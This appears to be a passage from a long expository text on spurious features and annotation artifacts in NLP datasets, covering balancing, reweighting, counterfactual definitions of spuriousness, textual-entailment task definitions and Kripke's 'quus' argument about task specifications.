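Edits can also rule out shortcuts without balancing every word. Any two of the four labeled reviews differ in two features, so the dataset never shows what happens when only one feature changes. If an editor changes "The pizza was good" to "The pizza was bad" and labels it negative, the pizza rule no longer fits. Gardner and colleagues describe this in terms of sensitivity, the number of features that would each reverse the correct label if changed alone. Under the sentiment rule, every review has a sensitivity of two,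 since changing either the adjective or the negation reverses the label. Under the pizza rule, the sensitivity is one. Widely scattered examples don't determine the sensitivity, and many learners that prefer simple rules will also prefer rules with low sensitivity. Pairs of similar examples with different labels set a minimum sensitivity.

### The source of the uniformity condition

The sampling model assumes an even split between labels. Suppose that 55.6 percent of the reviews with "amazing" in a large dataset are positive. The source may have been evenly split before someone rejected a fifth of the negative reviews, or nobody rejected anything and reviewers use "amazing" in positive reviews 55.6 percent of the time. The two explanations predict the same counts in any sample, however large. A high *z* is evidence against an even split in the data, but it can't show whether the imbalance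 came from the task or from the way people collected the examples.

Gardner and colleagues avoid this question by the way they define "artifact". In their model, a feature has an artifact if its observed share differs from 1/2 by a statistically significant amount. This definition matches the broader sense of "artifact" used so far only if the task itself would have produced an even split.

Gardner and colleagues' own analysis includes an exception. They applied the test to sentences in which a phrase could attach to either the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. They treated each pair of a verb and a preposition as a feature. The pair "have" and "of" almost always has the same label, but they say it isn't an artifact, because a phrase with "of"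 can attach to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic constructions. The imbalance looks much like that of "nobody" in SNLI. They could tell the two cases apart because they knew English grammar and what the inference task is supposed to test.

The condition also depends on what counts as a single feature, a choice that Gardner and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. The eight equally common reviews satisfy the condition when the features are the adjective, the negation and the dish. If the features are instead "praise" and "pizza", as in the discussion of Goodman, "praise" predicts the sentiment label perfectly and the task is no longer a competency problem. Gardner and colleagues can reply that words are the natural units because a system receives words as input but has to work out whether a review is praise. That is a sensible reason to prefer words, but it comes from a view about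 which abilities the task should test.

Now suppose someone labels the eight reviews by dish. The word "pizza" then predicts the label perfectly, and with enough examples the test would classify this intended feature as an artifact. Gardner and colleagues could reply that their claim doesn't apply, because sorting these sentences by dish doesn't require language understanding. But a researcher must already know that the labels stand for dishes to decide that. Eisenstein notes that the condition is both an assumption about language and a standard for datasets. As a standard, it doesn't have to describe how people write reviews, but someone still has to decide that a particular task should meet it.

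## Objections to calling every single-word correlation an artifact

Researchers can check Gardner and colleagues' condition by counting labels, without knowing how the text was written. Critics reply that researchers can't use these counts to distinguish a word that expresses the sentiment from one that merely tends to appear with it. They also argue that a dataset can meet the condition and still contain shortcuts, and that forcing real text to meet it would remove information that competent readers use.

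### Prediction and influence

Eisenstein makes the first argument with a probabilistic context-free grammar, which builds a sentence by repeatedly replacing one symbol with others, using rules that have fixed probabilities. His first rule picks a dish and a sentiment together.

| Dish and sentiment | Probability | With α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 35% |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 35% |
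| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 15% |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 15% |

Half of all reviews are about pizza, so the share of pizza reviews that are positive is

((1 + α)/4) / (1/2) = (1 + α)/2,

which is 70 percent when α = 0.4.

Further rules decide how a review expresses its sentiment. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews without negation ("was good" rather than "was not bad"), and β₋ the share of negative reviews without negation. Positive reviews use "good" when they have no negation, and negative reviews use it when they do. The share of reviews with "good" that are positive is therefore

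β₊ / (β₊ + 1 − β₋).

If 10 percent of the reviews in each class contain negation, both β₊ and β₋ are 0.9, and this share is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90 percent. In 1,000 reviews with these settings, we would expect the following.

| Word | Reviews with the word | Share positive | *z* | Does changing the word change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pizza | 500 | 70% | 8.9 | no |
| good | 500 | 90% | 17.9 | yes |
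| not | 100 | 50% | 0 | yes |

A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would leave the label the same. Sentiment is invariant to the dish being reviewed even though "pizza" predicts it, and it is not invariant to negation even though "not" doesn't predict it. So whether a word correlates with the label doesn't establish whether it influences the label. The statistical test also flags "good" about twice as strongly as "pizza", although "good" is the word that expresses the sentiment.

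Eisenstein's grammar also labels each review by dish, which reverses which words are relevant. Of the reviews with "good", 90 percent are positive. Of those positive reviews, 70 percent are about pizza, compared with 30 percent of the rest. In total, 66 percent of the reviews with "good" are about pizza, even though the word is irrelevant to someone sorting by dish.

Real datasets show a similar pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava studied online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. A known danger in this task is that a system treats a comment as toxic because it mentions a demographic group. When they ranked single words by pointwise mutual information, the top ten were all insults, which are close to what the task is meant to measure. None referred to any of the dataset's eight annotated groups. Their method, which uses a language model to propose patterns and then tests them, found ten patterns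 that covered six of the eight groups.

In training, the patterns' advantage over single-word lists depended on the correction method. Retraining only a network's last layer gave 71.8 percent accuracy on the worst-served group with the patterns and 68.2 percent with the best single-word list. With a different correction method, a single-word list did better, at 69.3 percent against 66.0 for the patterns.

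The problem also occurs outside text. *FiLoRA* (2026) measured how informative different features were about the labels in a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Facial expressions and irrelevant visual details were about equally informative, so the strength of the association couldn't distinguish them.

For every word in Eisenstein's grammar to be uninformative, α must be 0 and both β₊ and β₋ must be 1/2. Reviewers would have to negate half of what they write in both positive and negative reviews. "Not" is uninformative whenever both classes use it equally often, but "good" is uninformative only if the two classes' negation rates add up to one. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, and he concludes that very few grammars would meet them all. He also thinks Gardner and colleagues blame annotators too readily, since the 90 percent figure for "good" arises without anything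 one could reasonably call bias.

Eisenstein recommends concentrating on features that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change it, because these correlations are the least likely to hold in other settings. For example, a group of reviewers who dislike pizza is much easier to imagine than one that uses "amazing" to complain. He connects this to sparse mechanism shift, the principle that a change of setting usually alters only a few parts of a causal system. In language, how often people say particular things varies more between settings than what their words mean.

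This is a good reason to treat "pizza" and "good" differently, but it doesn't fully answer Gardner and colleagues. The meaning of "good" may be stable, but the 90 percent figure also depends on how often people use negation. A system that uses only the adjective is right about 90 percent of these reviews, but it would be right only half the time on a website where half the reviews contain negation. Eisenstein accepts that a system that relies on negation being rare hasn't learned to understand the language.

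A correlation can also be reliable when neither variable influences the other. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, so statisticians would call the correlation spurious, but it reflects a stable natural pattern and could be useful for prediction.

Applying the causal criterion also requires deciding whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Eisenstein treats the text as the cause, which suits an annotator who reads a review and then judges it. SNLI's workers started with a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. For such cases, he suggests asking whether the text would change if the label did. A worker asked for a false caption instead of a true one is more likely to write "nobody", so the label influences the word by this version of the criterion.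 Yet researchers first used the term "annotation artifact" for this sort of writing habit. Eisenstein leaves a fuller treatment of this case to future work and argues that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the particular task.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Counterfactual invariance puts "good" and "not" in the same class because changing either one reverses the sentiment, so it doesn't explain why researchers studying SNLI worried so much about negation. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a finer distinction based on two probabilities.

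The probability of necessity, PN, concerns examples that contain a feature and have a particular label *y*. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature:

PN = *P*(label ≠ *y* after the replacement | feature present, label = *y*).

The probability of sufficiency, PS, concerns examples without the feature that have some other label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce *y*:

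PS = *P*(label = *y* after the addition | feature absent, label ≠ *y*).

Both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over the contexts in which they apply.

In a movie review, "Titanic" usually has a PN and PS of zero, because naming a different film doesn't change the sentiment. The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", but if we blank out "not", we can no longer tell what the label should be, so "not" has a high PN. Its PS is low, because "not" doesn't produce a contradiction in every hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues argue that many features that researchers call spurious are like "not", and that a good system has to use them.

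A word's effect on the label can depend on the sentence. Names usually don't affect sentiment, but the sentiment of "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" depends on the name. Negation often affects whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, but if the premise is that a woman was happy, the hypothesis that she "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" would still be a contradiction without "not".

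Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, and call a feature spurious if this is above zero. They admit that the definition may be too strict, since context can probably change the effect of any feature, which would make every feature spurious. In practice, they suggest treating a feature as non-spurious if its PS is high. Taken literally, their definition comes close to Gardner and colleagues' claim, but it adds a way to separate irrelevant features from ones that are necessary but insufficient.

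The eight reviews show that the definition can also be lenient. The only negative reviews without "good" are the two that end in "was bad", and replacing "bad" with "good" makes both positive. For "good" and the positive label, PS is therefore 1 and spuriousness is zero, even though "not good" is negative. The definition excludes adding "good" to "was not bad", because that review is already positive. By the same reasoning, "not" has zero spuriousness for the negative label, while "pizza" has the maximum of 1 for either label. The results are less clear-cut for longer texts, because changing one "bad" to "good" in a review with five complaints won't make it positive.

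These calculations use the sentiment labels of all eight reviews. The dataset's four labels aren't enough to compute the PN of "pizza", which is 0 if the task is sentiment and 1 if the task is sorting by dish. Joshi and colleagues say that finding PN and PS requires either knowledge of the task or someone to label the altered examples.

They tested how the distinction affects training by fine-tuning RoBERTa on MNLI. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the ends of some hypotheses. Their necessary feature was word overlap, the share of words in the hypothesis that also appear in the premise. Overlap has a high PN because most changes to a shared word change the label. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The teacher paid the doctor".

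In one experiment, researchers sorted the examples into groups by each feature, balanced the labels within every group, then trained networks on one group and tested them on the other. Networks trained on examples with "!!" did about as well on examples without it, and vice versa. Networks trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially when the right answer was entailment, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. High-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. Inferring "the entire week" from "the whole week" requires knowing a synonym, while inferring "a cold place" from "the northern part of Canada" requires some geography.

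This is a harsher test than ordinary balancing, which would keep both groups in the training data. It shows that balancing the labels within one group doesn't teach a network to handle the other, but not that balancing is harmful. Joshi and colleagues agree that balancing generally helps, because it makes a network learn more from the rarer combinations.

Other methods try to delete the feature from the network's representation, the list of numbers it computes for an input. The researchers used one that repeatedly finds and removes a direction in these numbers that reveals the feature. Accuracy on the task had fallen sharply by the time overlap became hard to detect, while removing "!!" made little difference to accuracy. They also scored how easily a simple classifier could read each feature from the representation after several kinds of training, with higher scores for features that were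 easier to read.

| Training method | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Discarding examples to balance the labels | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The last two methods give more weight to examples in which the feature doesn't predict the label. None of the three methods made overlap harder to detect in the network. Two made "!!" harder to detect, though only discarding examples had a large effect. Joshi and colleagues explain that a network that understands "not good" must keep some information about "not".

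They present this as a problem for the view that a prediction should never rely on a single feature. But Gardner and colleagues' condition doesn't require a system to ignore "not". The eight equally common reviews meet the condition, yet a system can only label them all correctly by combining "not" with the adjective. The condition is about how labels split in the data, and a system's answers can also meet it while depending on every word. The experiments are a stronger objection to methods that try to erase a feature than to the condition itself.

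### What counts as one word

Besides words, Eisenstein lists bytes, sounds, pieces of words, phrases and whole sentences as possible features, and thinks the condition is more plausible for smaller units. The Turkish word "beğenmedim" means "I didn't like it". A researcher could balance each of the English words separately, but to balance the Turkish word they would have to find contexts that make a plain statement of dislike positive half the time. English also has fixed phrases that behave much like single words, so Eisenstein sees no reason in principle to consider only individual words spurious.

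Gardner and colleagues think words are an uncontroversial choice of feature but accept that researchers may want to control for more complex features too. Their exception for "have" with "of" shows a problem with applying the rule mechanically. To make that pair uninformative, someone would have to fill half of its examples with archaic sentences, and the dataset would then test a kind of English that hardly anyone uses.

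### Balancing words and balancing combinations

If single words can mislead because context changes their meaning, so can pairs of words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a training set of four texts. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner and colleagues' condition. But a system could memorize the pairs. It would then label "not very good" positive, because that phrase contains "very good", and it would have to guess at "good" on its own.

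After balancing single words, a researcher could balance pairs of words too. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the consequence with the XOR function, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone helps predict the output, but balancing the pairs requires adding a copy of every example with the opposite label.

| Input | Original label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|
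| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every input now appears equally often with each label, so there is nothing left to learn. The same would happen with the reviews, because the sentiment rule is the XOR of the adjective and the negation. Balancing every combination of features up to the length of the longest text always has this result. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the shortcuts while keeping enough to learn from, and whether anyone could find that amount.

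Gardner and colleagues can reply that they ask only for the first step, removing correlations between single words and labels. The original XOR table meets this condition, and a learner can still find the rule. This answers the worry that balancing removes all the information a learner needs, but the argument from context still gives no reason to stop at single words rather than go on to word pairs. The reason must therefore be practical. SNLI's 28,000 words form about 392 million possible pairs, nearly 700 times the number of its examples, so most pairs never occur and nobody could test them all.

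Schwartz and Stanovsky describe a related problem with filtering, in which a dataset's creators discard the examples that an existing model finds easy. Newer models then find subtler patterns in what remains. Scores rose from 47 to 93 percent on HellaSWAG, a common-sense test built this way, and from 79 to 90 percent on WinoGrande. The newer models may also have understood more, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from shortcuts. A filtering model that could use every pattern would leave only examples with no usable signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering and balancing remove some shortcuts and can improve generalization, but they object to treating complete balance as the goal.

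### Default meanings

Their other objection is that a perfectly balanced dataset would be undesirable even if someone could build one. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and listeners fill the gaps with default assumptions. Someone who asks who the president of the United States is normally means the current one, but the answer is Donald Trump in a conversation about 2019 and Josiah Bartlet in one about the first season of *The West Wing*. If these answers were all equally common in a dataset, a system trained on it would have no reason to prefer the usual one when the question has no context.

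Much common sense also consists of defaults that have exceptions. People are usually happy to receive a gift, but a particular gift may disappoint them. Schwartz and Stanovsky consider the ability to use such defaults central to understanding language. On this view, a system that treats "amazing" as praise unless something in the sentence indicates otherwise has learned something about English, not just annotators' habits.

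Defaults can also produce mistakes. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on movie reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell whether the writer was pleased, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99 percent confidence. Three methods for ranking words by influence each put "great" or "surprise" in the top three. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is, and suggest that systems should be able to decline to answer or ask for more information. They also make an exception for social stereotypes, where they don't want a system to assume, for instance, that a doctor is a man.

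Defenders of the condition have two replies. First, a balanced dataset can still teach facts that hold in a specific context. As Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge, it can leave open who is president in general while still showing who was president in 2022. Second, a system can learn defaults from pretraining, and researchers can use balanced datasets only to test whether it can override them. A default matters only when the text leaves the answer open. "The pizza was not good" is clearly negative, so a competent system classifies it correctly however often "good" expresses praise elsewhere.

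### Reweighting the training data

Serrano and colleagues tested whether making words less informative in the training data makes trained systems less dependent on them. They gave each example a weight that determined how much it counted in training, rather than adding or removing examples. A program searched for weights that would make every label equally common among the examples containing each word. The search covered thousands of words at once, using every word that appeared at least 100 times except three that never occurred with one of the labels.

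They used SNLI, MNLI, QNLI and QQP. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The table shows the average gap between a label's observed share and the share they would expect if the word or pair of adjacent words were uninformative.

| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before and after | Word pairs, before and after |
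|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 |
| MNLI | 6,854 | 0.022 → 0.084 | not reported |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 |

The weights reduced the imbalance of single words in three datasets and increased it in MNLI, which had little to begin with. The researchers left MNLI out of the next stage. In the other three datasets, they checked 200 randomly chosen pairs of adjacent words. The average imbalance of pairs rose in all three and more than doubled in SNLI.

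This could happen with the word "nobody." Among the SNLI training examples that contain it, 2,368 are contradictions and 13 are not. If the three labels are to have equal weight, those 13 must carry two thirds of the total, so each needs on average about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. Any phrase that happens to appear in those 13 examples then becomes strongly associated with their labels.

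To see what networks learned, Serrano and colleagues chose the 50 words most strongly associated with each label, leaving out very common words such as "the". They called a test example containing one of these words "usual" if it had the label associated with the word, and "unusual" if it had a different label. An example with several of the words could be both. If a network doesn't use the associations, its mistakes should be spread evenly between the two groups. The *p*-value is the probability of getting at least as many usual examples right if the mistakes were distributed at random, so a tiny value is strong evidence of bias.

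They fine-tuned RoBERTa three times on each version of the data. They also trained from scratch an LSTM, an older network that reads text in order, so that any bias it showed could not come from pretraining.

| Dataset | Largest *p* in three RoBERTa runs, original data | Reweighted data | LSTM, original data | Reweighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2 × 10^−23 | 3 × 10^−14 | 6 × 10^−83 | 2 × 10^−75 |
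| QNLI | 0.053 | 0.76 | 3 × 10^−61 | 2 × 10^−10 |
| QQP | 2 × 10^−17 | 1 × 10^−5 | about 10^−638 | about 10^−762 |

Nine of the twelve networks trained on reweighted data still showed strong evidence of bias. The exceptions were the three RoBERTa runs on QNLI, with *p*-values of 0.26, 0.37 and 0.76. The evidence was already weak when RoBERTa was trained on the original QNLI data, with *p*-values of 0.0057, 0.024 and 0.053. The LSTM trained on the same reweighted examples was clearly biased, so those examples still contained something that could lead a network to learn these associations. Pretraining may have helped RoBERTa avoid them, although the two networks also differ in design.

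Serrano and colleagues suggest several explanations. A network may learn the single-word associations indirectly, through the pairs that contain the words. The unusual examples may also be too few and too alike to learn from, however much weight they have. Some may also be poor examples. "Favorite" is associated with the neutral label in SNLI because a caption rarely reveals anyone's favorite thing, so a hypothesis that contains "favorite" but has another label may be odd. They conclude that rebalancing existing data may not be enough, and researchers may also have to change how models learn.

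The *p*-values indicate the strength of the evidence for bias, not the size of the bias. With many test examples, even a small difference in accuracy gives a tiny *p*-value. If the unusual examples are harder for other reasons, a network could also do worse on them without relying on the words. The average imbalance in SNLI fell by only about 30 percent, so some remaining bias is unsurprising. QQP is the better evidence, since its imbalance fell by about 70 percent and all its networks remained biased.

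On Gardner and colleagues' view, the experiment shows a weakness of reweighting, which is only one possible repair. Reweighting can't add new sentences to the data, but editing examples can. Still, the growth in word-pair imbalance supports Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument in real data, because making single words less informative made their combinations more informative.

### A definition and a test

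The objections are most persuasive against the condition as a definition of "artifact". Bell and Wang surveyed papers on spurious correlations in machine learning and found that very few used a formal causal definition. Researchers more often objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, differed from what a person would use, or caused social harm. All four objections arguably apply to the metal token in the X-ray scans. "Good" in a restaurant review is relevant, is what a person would use and does no obvious harm, and it fails on new data only where negation or sarcasm is more common. A definition that gives "good" a worse score than "pizza" matches none of these concerns very well.

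The condition is easier to defend as a requirement for a test of understanding. Gardner and colleagues say that researchers need such data to evaluate systems and "(presumably)" to train them, which makes their case for evaluation firmer. They also suggest collecting training and test data by different methods, so that quirks of the training data are less likely to help a system on the test. An artificial test can still be useful. Few people negate half of what they write, but a test in which half the reviews contain negation shows whether a system can handle it.

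Ravuru and Srivastava found that controlling for such words need not lower accuracy much in ordinary use. When they adjusted BERT to rely less on sentiment words that predicted the label in IMDb reviews, its accuracy fell from 92.07 percent to 91.85 with one method and 92.04 with another. This is weak evidence about a system that depends on the words being controlled for, because BERT had not depended on those sentiment words before the adjustment.

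Passing such a test doesn't prove much by itself, because balanced words guarantee only that no single-word rule does better than chance. A system could add one point for "good", subtract one for "not", and answer "positive" if the total is above zero. It would get "was good", "was bad" and "was not good" right and only "was not bad" wrong. On the eight equally common reviews, where no word is informative by itself, it would score 75 percent even though its rule doesn't account for how negation affects "bad".

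A low score can also be ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues compared results on HANS, which tests for reliance on shared words, with those on MNLI examples that have high word overlap. On the examples where entailment was the wrong answer, BERT scored 12.9 percent on HANS and 82.5 percent on MNLI, and RoBERTa scored 56.2 and 93.6 percent. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so a network may fail there because it hasn't learned the grammar. It may rely on shared words only when it has no better information to use.

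## What a written task description can settle

Both sides of the dispute about single words rely on knowing what a task is supposed to test, which labels alone don't reveal. People usually record this in a task specification, a written statement of what to label and by what standard. A specification for the reviews might read: "Label a review positive if the writer liked the food. Ignore which dish it is. Count 'not bad' as praise."

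The description adds information that the four labels lack. "Liked the food" names the property to judge. "Ignore which dish it is" excludes the pizza rule, even though that rule fits every label. The sentence about "not bad" settles how to label "The sushi was not bad", a review that isn't in the dataset and that some English speakers would call lukewarm.

The labels alone don't show whether to classify reviews by sentiment or by dish. Combined with the labels, the instruction to ignore the dish leaves only the sentiment rule, even though it doesn't give the answer for any review.

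A description can even distinguish features that coincide on every possible input, such as equal sides and equal angles in triangles. Anyone who reads "equal sides" knows how to label a rhombus, even if its angles differ. But descriptions have gaps too. The one above doesn't settle how to label "The pizza was good for the price", and its author may not notice the gap until an annotator asks.

### Instructions for textual entailment

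In natural language inference, much depends on the wording of the task description, because researchers have defined the task in several ways. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation where the premise is true. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) set a looser standard for an early competition. Under that standard, a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge. The paper called this definition "clearly not mature yet", but participants in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) received essentially the same one.

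Bowman and colleagues told SNLI's workers to use "only the caption and what you know about the world". These instructions also allow background knowledge, but the standard for entailment is higher, because the worker had to write a caption that was definitely true. If the premise is "John entered a million-ticket raffle" and the hypothesis is "John lost the raffle", the 2006 definition counts this as an entailment, because a reader would infer that John most likely lost. Under SNLI's standard the label is neutral, because the hypothesis might be true but isn't definitely true.

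The raffle example comes from *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), which looks for cases where the standard definition gives the wrong answer and revises the definition to fix them.

| Text | Hypothesis | Problem with the standard definition | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lions are dangerous | I am reading something right now | Readers would infer this from the fact that they are reading | They must infer it from the text |
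| All your base are belong to us | The author of the text is not a native English speaker | Readers would infer this from the bad grammar | They must infer it from what the text means |
| Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath | Charles does not have an extreme fear of bathing | The idea wouldn't occur to most readers | It is enough that they would be justified in inferring it |
| John entered a million-ticket raffle | John lost the raffle | It is very likely, but the text leaves it open | Readers must be justified in inferring that it is true, not just likely |

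Each revision changes which evidence a system can properly use. Bad grammar, for example, is good evidence that a writer isn't a native speaker, so a system could use it under the standard definition, but it would be a shortcut under the revised one.

Korman and colleagues also define entailment relative to a group of readers. A text entails a hypothesis for a group if a typical member would be justified in inferring what the hypothesis means from what the text means. Chemists can infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green from "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green", but most people can't, because they don't know that the formula and the name refer to the same compound. Even a careful definition of entailment therefore leaves some labels undecided until someone specifies the group.

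### Whether two sentences describe the same event

Bowman and colleagues designed SNLI partly to avoid a problem in earlier datasets, where the correct label often depended on whether two sentences were about the same event or two phrases referred to the same thing.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label if they refer to the same event or thing | Label without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean | A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean | contradiction | neutral |
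| A tourist visited New York | A tourist visited the city | entailment | neutral |
| Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court | I had a sandwich for lunch today | contradiction | neutral |

A dataset needs a consistent policy on whether annotators assume that two sentences describe the same event, but Bowman and colleagues found problems with both options. If annotators never assume it, they will find contradictions only between sweeping general claims. If they always assume it, they will have to label unrelated sentences as contradictions, such as one about a judge's appointment and one about someone's lunch.

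Bowman and colleagues addressed this by having both sentences describe the same photograph. If the premise is "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker can safely assume the dog is the most prominent thing in the photo and write a false caption about it. They say this greatly reduces the problem but doesn't completely solve it.

Assuming that both sentences describe the same photo changes the labels of ordinary pairs. All five annotators judged that "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road". Both sentences could be true if they came from unrelated news stories, so "lonely" is evidence of a contradiction only because they describe the same scene.

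"Sleeping" is one of the words that give away the label in SNLI, where it often indicates a contradiction. That label depends on the instructions, which tie both sentences to the same photo. Without a shared photo, the man who inspects a uniform and the man who is sleeping could be different people, so the label would be neutral. The instructions therefore affected both the correct labels and the available shortcuts. A system trained only on the labeled sentence pairs is not given these instructions. It has to infer from the labels that the two sentences share a scene, but the labels also partly fit the simpler rule that "sleeping" indicates a contradiction.

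The frequency of each label also depends on the instructions. SNLI has about equal numbers of all three labels because each worker wrote one caption of each kind. When researchers relabeled the earlier entailment datasets with three categories for the Stanford NLP Group's *Stanford Contradiction Corpora*, only about 10 percent of the pairs were contradictions.

During data collection, Bowman and colleagues kept adding to a list of frequently asked questions for workers, which included a warning against reusing one sentence for many captions. Even so, all five judgments agreed for only 58 percent of the pairs they checked. In one pair, the premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. The instructions don't settle whether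 a smiling woman is definitely happy.

### How precise a definition should be

Soon after the first entailment competition, researchers disagreed about how much the task's definition should settle. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) summarizes the exchange. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch argued in 2005 for a more precise definition that would limit the use of world knowledge and separate different kinds of inference. They wanted to distinguish entailment from conventional implicature, which comes from the conventional meaning of particular words (as "but" suggests a contrast), and from conversational implicature, which a listener infers from the speaker's choice of what to say.

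"Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" is an example of conversational implicature. Readers infer that some passengers died, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. But the sentence would still be literally true if everyone had survived. Korman and colleagues count this inference as an entailment, though it would not be one under a definition restricted to strict logical consequence.

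In 2006, Manning objected to prescribing which inferences annotators may draw. He wanted the task to be natural for people without special training and thought language systems should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. Both sides of the debate preferred the word "inference" to "entailment", since the task had moved away from entailment's meaning in logic.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a choice between a precise definition that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined. They find that the field has reached no formal consensus since then but has clearly moved toward Manning's approach, as in SNLI and MNLI. That approach makes it easier to collect labels that reflect ordinary reading, but its written description excludes fewer rules, so the task is defined more by annotators' shared habits. A researcher could learn more about which features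 the task intends from Zaenen and colleagues' approach, if annotators could apply it consistently.

### Kripke's "quus"

There is a more basic objection to relying on descriptions, which is that words may leave as much open as labels do. Saul Kripke develops it in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), drawing on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose that someone has done many additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus", written ⊕:

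*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All the person's past sums fit quus as well as plus. If someone asks them for 68 + 57, they will answer 125 and insist that this follows from what they have always meant by "plus". A skeptic suggests that they meant quus, in which case they should answer 5. Goodman's riddle is about which prediction the evidence supports, whereas Kripke asks what makes it true that a person meant one rule and not another.

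Kripke argues that the skeptic's doubt remains even if the person learned a general method and not just a list of sums. Suppose the method for adding two numbers is to count out two heaps of marbles, combine them and count the result. The person has also used "count" only a finite number of times, so they may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that the answer is 5 for any combined heap if either original heap had 57 or more marbles. Any explanation of "count" will use further words, and the skeptic can reinterpret those too.

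Predicting what the person would answer doesn't solve the problem either, because what people would answer isn't always what they mean. People make mistakes in arithmetic, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime.

The same argument applies to the review task. A skeptic could interpret "liked the food" to mean liking the food in the four labeled reviews and eating pizza in all the others. The task's author could add a sentence to rule this out, but the skeptic could reinterpret that sentence too.

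Kripke responds by appealing to shared practice. He accepts that no fact about a person considered in isolation makes it true that they mean plus. But a community can reasonably say that someone means plus if their answers agree with its own often enough, and it will correct them if they don't. The people who write and follow the review instructions belong to such a community, because they learned words like "liked" by using them with others and being open to correction.

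The community's past use is finite too, so it also fits quus. This is an objection to the view that shared practice provides the missing fact about meaning, but Kripke doesn't claim that it does. He describes the conditions under which people accept that someone has understood a word. His account helps explain how annotators who have never met can follow the same description, although it doesn't guarantee that they will agree on unfamiliar cases.

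A simpler reply is that a description only has to exclude the rules that the people or systems doing the task might actually follow. "Ignore which dish it is" excludes the pizza rule for any ordinary reader. A skeptic can invent another interpretation, but nobody is going to adopt it. This reply leaves Kripke's question about meaning unanswered, but it is a good answer to the objection that a written description can't help specify a task.

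It is hard to know which unintended features a learner might use. Bowman and colleagues could address the same-event problem because they had seen it in earlier datasets, but they had less reason to expect that the word "sleeping" would become a clue to the label. A neural network may even use patterns that people can't perceive. An author can exclude all of these features at once by naming the intended property, but only if the learner already understands the name.

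### Keeping the examples and changing the words

Researchers can test whether a learner uses a task description by changing the description while keeping the labeled examples the same. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) did this with AmbiBench, a set of six simple classification tasks. In one pair of tasks, the answer (X or Y) depends either on whether the subject of a sentence is human or on whether the location is indoors.

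Each prompt had one labeled example of each class, followed by a new sentence to label. If "The bear is in the meadow" is X and "The researcher is in the museum" is Y, the labels could depend on either the subject or the location. An informative instruction named the intended feature, as in "Output 'X' if the sentence contains an animal and 'Y' otherwise". In the uninformative version, "category withheld" replaced the name. Tamkin and colleagues gave each model 720 prompts with each type of instruction and recruited a new human participant for every prompt.

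When the instruction didn't name the category, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. The exception was the negation task, where people scored 100 percent. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that people find negation especially noticeable, which biased them toward the intended feature even without being told to use it.

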